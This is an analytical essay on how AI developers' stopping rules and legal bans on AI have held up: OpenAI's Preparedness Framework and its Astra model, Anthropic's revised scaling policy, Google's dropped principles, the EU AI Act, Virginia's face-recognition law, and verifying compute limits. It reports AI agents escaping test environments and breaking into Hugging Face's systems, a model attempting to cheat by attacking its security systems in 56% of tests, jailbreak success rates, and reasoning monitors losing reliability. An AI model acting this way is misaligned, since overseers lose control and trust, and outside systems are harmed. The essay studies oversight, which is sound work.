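AI developers have been subject to limits for less time than whalers or chemists, but their record concerns AI itself. In 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published rules on when they would stop developing a model. All three companies have since rewritten their rules. Google's list included outright bans. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules were conditional from the start, although many people took Anthropic's as a promise to stop.

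### OpenAI's Critical level

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff graded each model with and without safeguards, rating its risk as low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Only models that scored high or lower with safeguards "can be developed further", and OpenAI could release only those that scored medium or lower.

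OpenAI did not forbid Critical models outright. It could continue training one only after safeguards brought its score down to High, though in the meantime it could do work that made the model safer. In a worked example, staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity when its training ends within six months. The company stops training it until the safeguards are ready, and an outside auditor confirms that they work before the model reaches Critical. OpenAI called pausing a "last resort", though a potentially necessary one. Its chief executive would normally decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

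OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these rules in April 2025. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. Another passage required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard it had to meet and would judge its own compliance.

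One change made the rule stricter by making the Critical level for hacking much easier to reach. In 2023 a model reached it if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, but nobody could test a model on all software. The 2025 version required this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Both versions also covered a model that could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

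Other changes loosened the rules. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It also added an escape clause that allowed it to lower its own safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To use the clause, OpenAI had to say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more careful than the competitor. This is narrower than the escape clause Karnofsky had suggested in 2024, which let a company drop its commitments altogether.

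Commentators disagreed about how much OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bound the company. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz summed up the old Critical level as "do not train further". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the monitoring project ailabwatch found the new version better organised but not "much of a commitment", because it left open how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

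OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

In the summer of 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research computers. The pause covered some of the training of its next flagship model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in.

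OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical cyber capability. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

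Eleven days later, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold, along with its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 28 August it restarted a large run intended for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. Experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

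OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

### What the safeguards cost and how well they tested

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. The estimate leaves out computers doing other work, so monitoring uses less than a fifth of the company's total computing power, but it is still expensive. The system looks for activity such as unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting it. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In the incident that Sanders cites to support his ban, the company took nearly two weeks to notice what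 its agents were doing.

When OpenAI tested its models with a set of jailbreaks asking for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This would not be enough protection alone, because an attacker who tried 20 different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915<sup>20</sup>). OpenAI therefore also uses separate programs to screen requests and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

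In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave each model extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is strong evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol under those conditions, but weaker evidence that Astra never cheats, since even no attempts in 100 tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

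OpenAI's monitors, however, partly depend on reading the model's written reasoning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own safety documentation shows a real decline in how easily people can monitor that reasoning for signs of misalignment.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to vetted people doing defensive work. It acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* describes frustration among paying users who had expected immediate access, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "messy rollout". By 29 September, Astra was powering dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, according to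 an addition to the model's safety documentation (OpenAI, 2026).

### Did the threshold work?

There is a good case that OpenAI's stopping rule worked. The company found a dangerous ability before release, acted while it was still unsure, held back its most important product and paid for better safeguards. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not go ahead with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

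However, OpenAI paused training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, not the threshold, and it would probably have improved its security afterwards even if Astra had been a weaker model. The Critical rule seems to have mattered more for the measures specific to Astra, such as monitoring the model whenever it used tools and restricting access to its hacking abilities.

Critics can reply that OpenAI replaced a halt with a list of requirements. The 2025 text called for a halt in development, but the company paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls, and smaller-scale work continued throughout. It wrote the requirements in August and decided by 1 September that it had met them. It said in general terms that the safeguards had to keep attackers from misusing Astra and catch the model quickly if it misbehaved, but it published no pass mark. Under the framework,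 staff are supposed to set a target for how well each safeguard must work, but outsiders cannot tell whether 91.5% met a target set beforehand or was simply the best OpenAI's engineers could do.

The requirements also came late. In OpenAI's 2023 example, the company had six months' warning, so engineers could finish the safeguards before the model became dangerous. With Astra, it reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of test results from a model it had already built. In the example, an outside auditor also had to confirm the safeguards before development continued. OpenAI promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but it decided on its own to restart training.

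Even OpenAI's 2023 rule let the company continue with good enough safeguards, so OpenAI did not abandon a ban. It followed the rule's purpose more closely than its wording. A company less worried about hacking could have done much less under the same wording.

The framework is now out of date. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August the company said it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework to cover training and release together. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version since, so it seems to have released its first Critical model under rules it had expected to update before such a model existed.

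### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind (quoted by Mowshowitz). The policy had an escape clause from the start, and Anthropic widened it twice. Williams and Freund quote the first two versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but wrote in a personal capacity.

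| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards it thought necessary |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Unless it had a clear lead, or had strong evidence that all its close competitors were keeping the risk contained |

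The 2023 clause would hardly ever have applied. The 2024 clause could have applied to any careless competitor, although Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund explain that before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them too or it has a clear lead.

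Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but only for models that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI or weapons development. One promise applies when no competitor will soon have such a model, and the other applies when every competitor that will is demonstrably careful. Neither applies if even one careless company is near the frontier. Because several companies are racing one another, this is the most likely situation, and it is also when a pause would be most expensive. Some protections remain unconditional, including the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic introduced in 2025.

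### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic also changed what its thresholds covered. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic made this threshold a "checkpoint", which prompted only more testing and faster preparation. The company had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for the stronger safeguards. That decision may well have been right, since it wrote the original threshold before it understood the danger well.

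The timing of some later changes looks worse. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it first put its stronger safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed their security standard, which no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic changed requirements "when inconvenient".

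A similar thing happened with AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to show that it had dealt with the most pressing risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which applies to models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

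Anthropic had promised to write sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the day it announced the model. Version 3.0 also added a sabotage threshold for models that people rely on heavily. But Anthropic had replaced a threshold just as its models were coming close to it, which is when a change is hardest for outsiders to trust.

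### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main reason was the same as the one behind METR's escape clause: a company that stops alone can fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic would then lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of the problem, before any competitor had forced it to choose.

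Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Like Karnofsky, it argued that ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It added that governments had become more interested in economic growth than in AI safety. Karnofsky thought certain safeguards were out of reach, and the company cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining those safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

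In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It must get a report reviewed by outsiders only if the report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic if it could not meet its own safety standard: pause and fall behind; keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its own models added little risk; or drop the promise and explain why. They thought the third was best. They had never considered a pause likely, so they thought little had been lost in practice. They also welcomed reports on models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released. No other leading developer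 published such reports in a structured way.

Williams and Freund's remaining objections are serious. A pause would have shown governments that Anthropic believed the danger was real, and they will not react the same way to a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends a release. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies since 2023, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use Anthropic's example to justify weakening theirs without publishing anything new in return.

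Mowshowitz also prefers an openly withdrawn promise to a secretly broken one, but he gives more weight to the fact that a promise was broken. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, another employee, admitted that he and colleagues had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement.

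The written policy supports Anthropic's defence, because it always allowed revision. But a commitment is useful largely because others can rely on it. Critics may hold back, researchers may take jobs there, and competitors may match the promise because they expect the company to keep it. Anthropic benefited from some of that trust before it had to give up anything to earn it. Mowshowitz concludes that people should now treat its policies as statements of intent.

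Chris Painter of METR warned that losing clear points at which development has to stop could let danger rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic has revised the policy three more times. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It also clarified that the AI research threshold meant doubling the overall rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. All four versions appeared within about three months, which left outsiders little time to judge any of them.

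### The delay of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold applies if the company either observes a sufficient speed-up or expects one. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen current models do, which was more cautious than waiting for proof.

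Reaching the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.0, the company had to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its important development work, test its models for misalignment, and publish the findings with an outside review. It recommended that every developer at this level make a strong argument that its systems would not cause a catastrophe, but it did not commit to doing so itself no matter what its competitors did.

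Anthropic then delayed its next model anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved, which is a traditional conditional threshold.

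The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length, partly because staff can keep improving their methods while the main run waits. The estimate does not account for how Anthropic uses the time. If the company fixes a serious security weakness before January, the delay could reduce risk by much more than a three-day postponement would.

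In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week pause in one training run, while other research continues, probably doesn't meet that condition. Still, nine months after dropping its promise to delay models, Anthropic delayed one, and there is no sign that it ever did so while the promise was in force. A written commitment may therefore matter less than whether a company's leaders think a pause is worthwhile and affordable at the time. But they can end a voluntary delay as easily as they began it.

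### Google's list

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew its contract, and in June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue.

Google's list contained both bans and a threshold. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. No safeguard could exempt a use from these bans. For technologies likely to cause overall harm, however, Google allowed itself to proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

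Google removed the whole list in February 2025, more than six and a half years after adopting it. In the accompanying announcement, James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should win it. Under the new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google can now consider building a weapon it would previously have had to refuse, as long as it decides the oversight is adequate.

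### Evidence about bans and evidence about thresholds

Of the limits described here, only Google's prohibitions were outright bans, and they covered uses rather than capabilities. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ever promised not to build a certain kind of model no matter what safeguards it had. Their record therefore cannot show whether such a ban would last, so Anthropic's broken promise does not prove that bans fail, and Astra does not prove that a ban was unnecessary.

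Google's list shows that a company can drop an outright ban as easily as a conditional one, which counts against the view that bans last because they are simple. The promise not to build weapons was easy to understand, and employees had fought for it, but Google could withdraw it without anyone else's permission.

The list gives the displacement argument little support. Google deleted the bans in one step and cited competition as a reason. If displacement had ended them, Google would first have used its exception for harmful technologies more and more freely, until the bans beside it looked out of place. Google replaced the bans with conditions, as the American authorities did with their ban on certain genetic experiments. But Google's conditions arrived when the bans ended, so they cannot have weakened the bans beforehand.

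OpenAI met requirements that were within its reach, as Anthropic did with its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Their thresholds have so far been good at producing safeguards, but neither company has yet kept a rule that would have stopped its main work for a year while competitors carried on.

The Critical rule may have helped OpenAI resist pressure to release Astra immediately. A pledge never to build such models might have achieved more, but OpenAI might never have made one. Each company wrote its own rule, applied it and could change it. Because nobody outside the company could enforce either a ban or a threshold, it is hard to separate the effects of choosing one over the other from the effects of having no outside enforcement.

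## Legal bans on uses of AI

Google could delete its promise not to build weapons because no law required the company to keep it. Some governments have banned some uses of AI by law, usually alongside conditional rules for similar systems. The European Union and Virginia have since revised their bans.

### The European Union's bans and conditions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans certain practices. The original list took effect in February 2025 and covers AI that:

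- manipulates or deceives people into harmful decisions
- exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty
- scores people on their behaviour or character and treats them unfairly as a result
- predicts that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- builds face databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- reads emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
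- infers race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from a person's body or face
- identifies people live in public places for the police, with exceptions

Other systems are legal if they meet certain conditions. The act calls AI "high-risk" if people use it for decisions such as hiring, marking exams or granting credit, or if it is a safety component in products such as medical devices. Developers of these systems have to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

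Companies whose general-purpose models pass the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act must test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The act sets no level of ability at which a model is banned outright, although the European Commission can order a company to withdraw one.

A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

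### When police may identify people live

The ban on live identification has the most detailed exceptions. Police may use it when "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes:

1. To search for particular missing people or victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. To prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. To find a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

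Even then, police can only look for a specific person, within limits on time and place. They have to assess the effect on people's rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If the application fails, they must stop and delete the results.

A country has to pass its own law to use any of these exceptions, and it can allow all three, some or none. The default is therefore a ban, but in a country that adopts all three, the rule works much like a strict threshold.

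The ban also covers only live identification. Searching recorded footage for a face is a high-risk use, which is legal under certain conditions. In March 2025 Hungary allowed its police to use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Budapest Pride. Attending one is a minor offence and not among the 16 crimes, so identifying the marchers live would have broken the ban. Identifying them from photographs the next day would have fallen under the looser rules, though either method could frighten people away from a march.

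### What the 2026 amendments changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the act, mainly to give companies more time. The resulting regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. It added bans and delayed many of the conditions. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended text, counts ten banned practices, up from eight, and finds that the regulation did not roll back anything already in force.

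| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Two new bans | None | December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Conditions for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Conditions for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The new bans, which took effect on 2 December, cover "nudification" apps and AI that produces child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Commission had not proposed them, but Parliament and the member governments added them after users of xAI's Grok generated sexualised images of real people in the winter of 2025–26. Under the deal they reached in May, the bans apply to systems sold to make such images and to systems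 sold without reasonable measures to prevent users from making them. The second part is in effect a threshold, since a company can sell an image generator capable of making these images if its safeguards are good enough.

The EU's bans grew, which is evidence against the argument that thresholds displace bans as companies get used to conditional rules. The evidence is only weak, because most of the conditions had not yet taken effect and few large companies make money from nudification apps. But it does suggest that lawmakers find it easier to ban a use that has just outraged the public than to start enforcing conditions on thousands of companies.

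The delay also postponed the AI Act's conditions for high-risk systems used in law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Searching recorded footage for faces falls outside the ban on live identification, and until December 2027 police who do it will have to follow data protection law but not the postponed conditions.

### Whether the act covers tests inside a company

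The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after AI agents from both companies got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing.

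The argument is strongest for models that nobody outside the company can use, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. But the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks another company's computers is plainly acting in the real world. The lawyers could answer that the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to escape. Some duties also start before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, and it can often work this out before training ends.

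Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies this month, which may settle the question.

The exemption also limits the bans in Article 5, which forbid selling, putting into service or using the listed systems. A company could build and test a social scoring system in its laboratory without breaking the ban, as long as it never released the system or used it on the public. A ban on superintelligence with the same exemption would not stop laboratory work, where the danger could begin.

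### Virginia's ban on police face recognition

Virginia's legislature moved from a near-ban to a threshold in a year. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2021) reads, "No local law-enforcement agency shall purchase or deploy facial recognition technology" unless a statute expressly authorises it. A law that did not mention the technology would not be enough. Departments already using it had to stop on 1 July 2021.

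The act did not cover the State Police, and legislators from both parties regarded it as temporary, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. They replaced it with the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), which let police use the technology for 14 purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a witness or a dead body. The new law still barred police from tracking an identified person through public places in real time, building a face database from live video, or using a match to show probable cause for a search or arrest warrant.

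To meet the accuracy condition, an algorithm had to score "at least 98 percent true positives" on at least one relevant dataset of photographs in a test run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. It also had to show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity and sex, but the act gave no number for "minimal".

### What the 98% measures

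*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) describes how NIST tests the kind of search police run. Companies submit algorithms, which search for a face among photographs of up to 12 million people. NIST keeps the photographs secret so that developers cannot train on them. A true positive is a search that finds the right person when that person is in the database.

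The result depends heavily on the photographs. With good portraits, the best algorithms missed close to 0.1% of the people they should have found. With photographs from kiosks resembling cash machines, where people look down or stand partly out of the frame, even the more accurate algorithms often missed over 20%. An algorithm could therefore pass on police mugshots and do badly on images from a shop's security camera. *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, a 2022 critique, pointed out that the act required an algorithm to pass on only one dataset.

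State officials later made the test stricter. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) required an algorithm to reach 98% on either three datasets that test database searches or five that test whether two photographs show the same person. The second option is an odd fit for police work, because police usually don't know whose face they have.

A more serious weakness is that the 98% leaves out false positives, which are matches to the wrong person. Virginia used scores from searches with no minimum similarity, so the algorithm always returned its closest match, however poor. Suppose police run 100 such searches and the culprit is in the database in half of them. An algorithm with a 98% score ranks the right person first in 49 of those 50 searches. In the other 50, the top match is an innocent person. In total, 51 of the 100 top matches are wrong, even though the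 algorithm passes the test.

People are supposed to catch these mistakes by reviewing the candidates, but the 98% figure does not measure how well they do it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches by March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

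Virginia could have required a minimum similarity, but that would have made the algorithms miss more people. When NIST allowed a false match in only one in a thousand searches for people who were not in the database, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in it, so neither would have reached the act's figure of 98%. That figure was achievable partly because it did not count false matches, the error most likely to get an innocent person jailed.

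### How Virginia's ban came back

The 2022 act expired on 1 July 2026. Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a guide to new laws for police and prosecutors, records the expiry and lists no replacement. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows the 2021 wording back in force for campus police from that date. Because the whole act expired, the bar on local police using facial recognition also returned. Northern Virginia Magazine's *These New Virginia Laws Go Into Effect July 1, 2026* (2026) mistakenly reported that police would now be allowed to use the technology.

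Hardly any department used the permission. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. In a survey, however, 3 of 154 departments said they had used it. Two had not reported it because they wanted to protect investigations, which the act allowed, and the third did not know it had to report. The others mostly lacked the money or had never considered using it, and only eight complained about the rules. The Virginia State Police, which stopped using its software in March 2024, ran no searches in 2025, according to its *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026).

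The displacement argument assumes that people come to depend on what a threshold permits. In Virginia they did not, so few had a reason to defend the permission to use face recognition when it expired. The expiry date mattered a great deal because the ban returned unless legislators acted, and they probably would have acted if every police department had been solving cases with the technology.

The restored ban may be harder to enforce than the threshold was. The 2022 act required departments to publish yearly reports and made it a crime for an officer to run an unauthorised search. The restored 2021 wording does neither. The 2021 act never covered the State Police, so the conditions that applied to them also seem to be gone.

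### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and many other countries' AI laws have similar exclusions. Limits on military AI may therefore depend on the restrictions a supplier can negotiate in its contracts.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

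Amodei refused, but he gave different reasons for the two limits. He considered mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democracy, which is an argument for an outright ban. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but said today's AI was not reliable enough to control them, and he offered to work with the department on improving its reliability. This is closer to an argument for a conditional ban, which would lift once the technology was reliable enough.

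Officials answered that they had no plans for either use and that a private company should not decide how the military operates. They also argued that existing rules were enough, because mass surveillance was already illegal and the department's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Amodei objected that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

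The department cited a conditional rule, its policy on human judgement, as a reason a ban was unnecessary. This is an example of the third premise of the displacement argument. But there is no sign that the policy caused the dispute, since Hegseth wanted to remove suppliers' limits in general.

Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. The company accepted all lawful uses but said the contract and its technical safeguards ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit clause against deliberately using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

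Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another procurement law, so the company remained shut out of defence contracts while that case continued. Both rulings were interim, and neither court decided whether a supplier has a right to impose such limits.

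Anthropic kept its two bans despite considerable losses, which counts against the idea that companies always drop a limit when it starts to hurt them. But the bans applied only to Anthropic's customers. The department could buy from another company, so Anthropic could refuse to take part in a use but could not prevent it.

### Whether any law bans a capability

Nearly all these bans concern what people do with AI. A National Law Review survey of European and American rules concludes that they "do not ban AI capability".

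Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found roughly five capability prohibitions in binding law, compared with about 45 bans on uses. They count any rule aimed at what a system can do as a capability prohibition, so the category is much broader than bans on building models above some level of ability. Neither the AI Act nor Virginia's law contains a ban of that kind. The bills to ban superintelligence would impose one, but no legislature has passed them.

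The study leaves out defence, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Still, it covers many of the governments that might sign an international ban, and few of them are ready to enforce one. A capability ban requires tests before release, yet outside the EU none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the bodies these governments have set up to test AI lack the power to act on the results.

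Most of these governments also face models built abroad, by companies they can neither license nor tax. They can punish a local employer for using AI to read workers' emotions, but they can't easily make a Californian company train a different model. A use ban is also easier for the company, which can sell the same model everywhere and change its terms or documentation for each market, whereas a capability ban could force it to alter the model or leave the country.

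Banning one use of a technology also takes less away from customers than banning the technology itself. If a government bans the live tracking of faces, people can still unlock their phones with facial recognition, and police may still be able to identify a body. A ban on facial recognition itself would end all of these uses and give many more people a reason to oppose it. This may be the main reason use bans are easier to keep, since earlier technology bans tended to last when people had little need for what was forbidden.

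Bans on particular uses of AI would be a poor substitute for a ban on superintelligence, because authorities can enforce them only after somebody has misused a system. A court can compensate a person whom police wrongly identified using AI, but it could not provide a remedy if superintelligence caused human extinction, as some people fear.

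## Whether a ban on an AI capability can be verified

A government that bans an AI capability, rather than a use, hopes to stop a dangerous system before anyone can misuse it. To enforce the ban, it needs to know when a company or a rival country is building such a system. Supporters of outright bans often argue that breaches are easier to detect when the permitted amount is zero. Under a treaty that forbids all landmines, for example, an inspector only has to find one to establish a breach, rather than count whether an army has more than a permitted 10,000.

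A ban is easier to verify when inspectors can recognise the banned object. A dangerous AI model is a file of numbers that looks much like the file of a harmless one, and nobody can tell what it can do without running it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it, as OpenAI did with Astra. If the model turns out to have a banned capability, the developer has already broken the ban. Lawmakers who want to act earlier have to forbid something they can measure in advance, and they usually choose the computing power used in training.

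A complete shutdown of computing power is easy to verify, because a data centre without electricity cannot train anything. But it would also stop all the ordinary AI that most prohibitionists want to keep. Once some training is legal, inspectors have to check that it stays within a limit.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how countries such as the United States and China could check that neither was secretly carrying out a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart focus on the size of training runs because nobody yet knows how to classify AI development as safe or dangerous, though they expect size to become a worse guide to danger over time. They assume that a government trying to cheat would be willing to spend billions of dollars on evading inspectors. Scher later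 worked on the MIRI draft treaty.

Inspectors would start by finding the AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could register each new chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. Existing chips are harder to trace, because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record.

A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together could narrow down its position. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make a different chip reply in its place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a government with physical access to the hardware.

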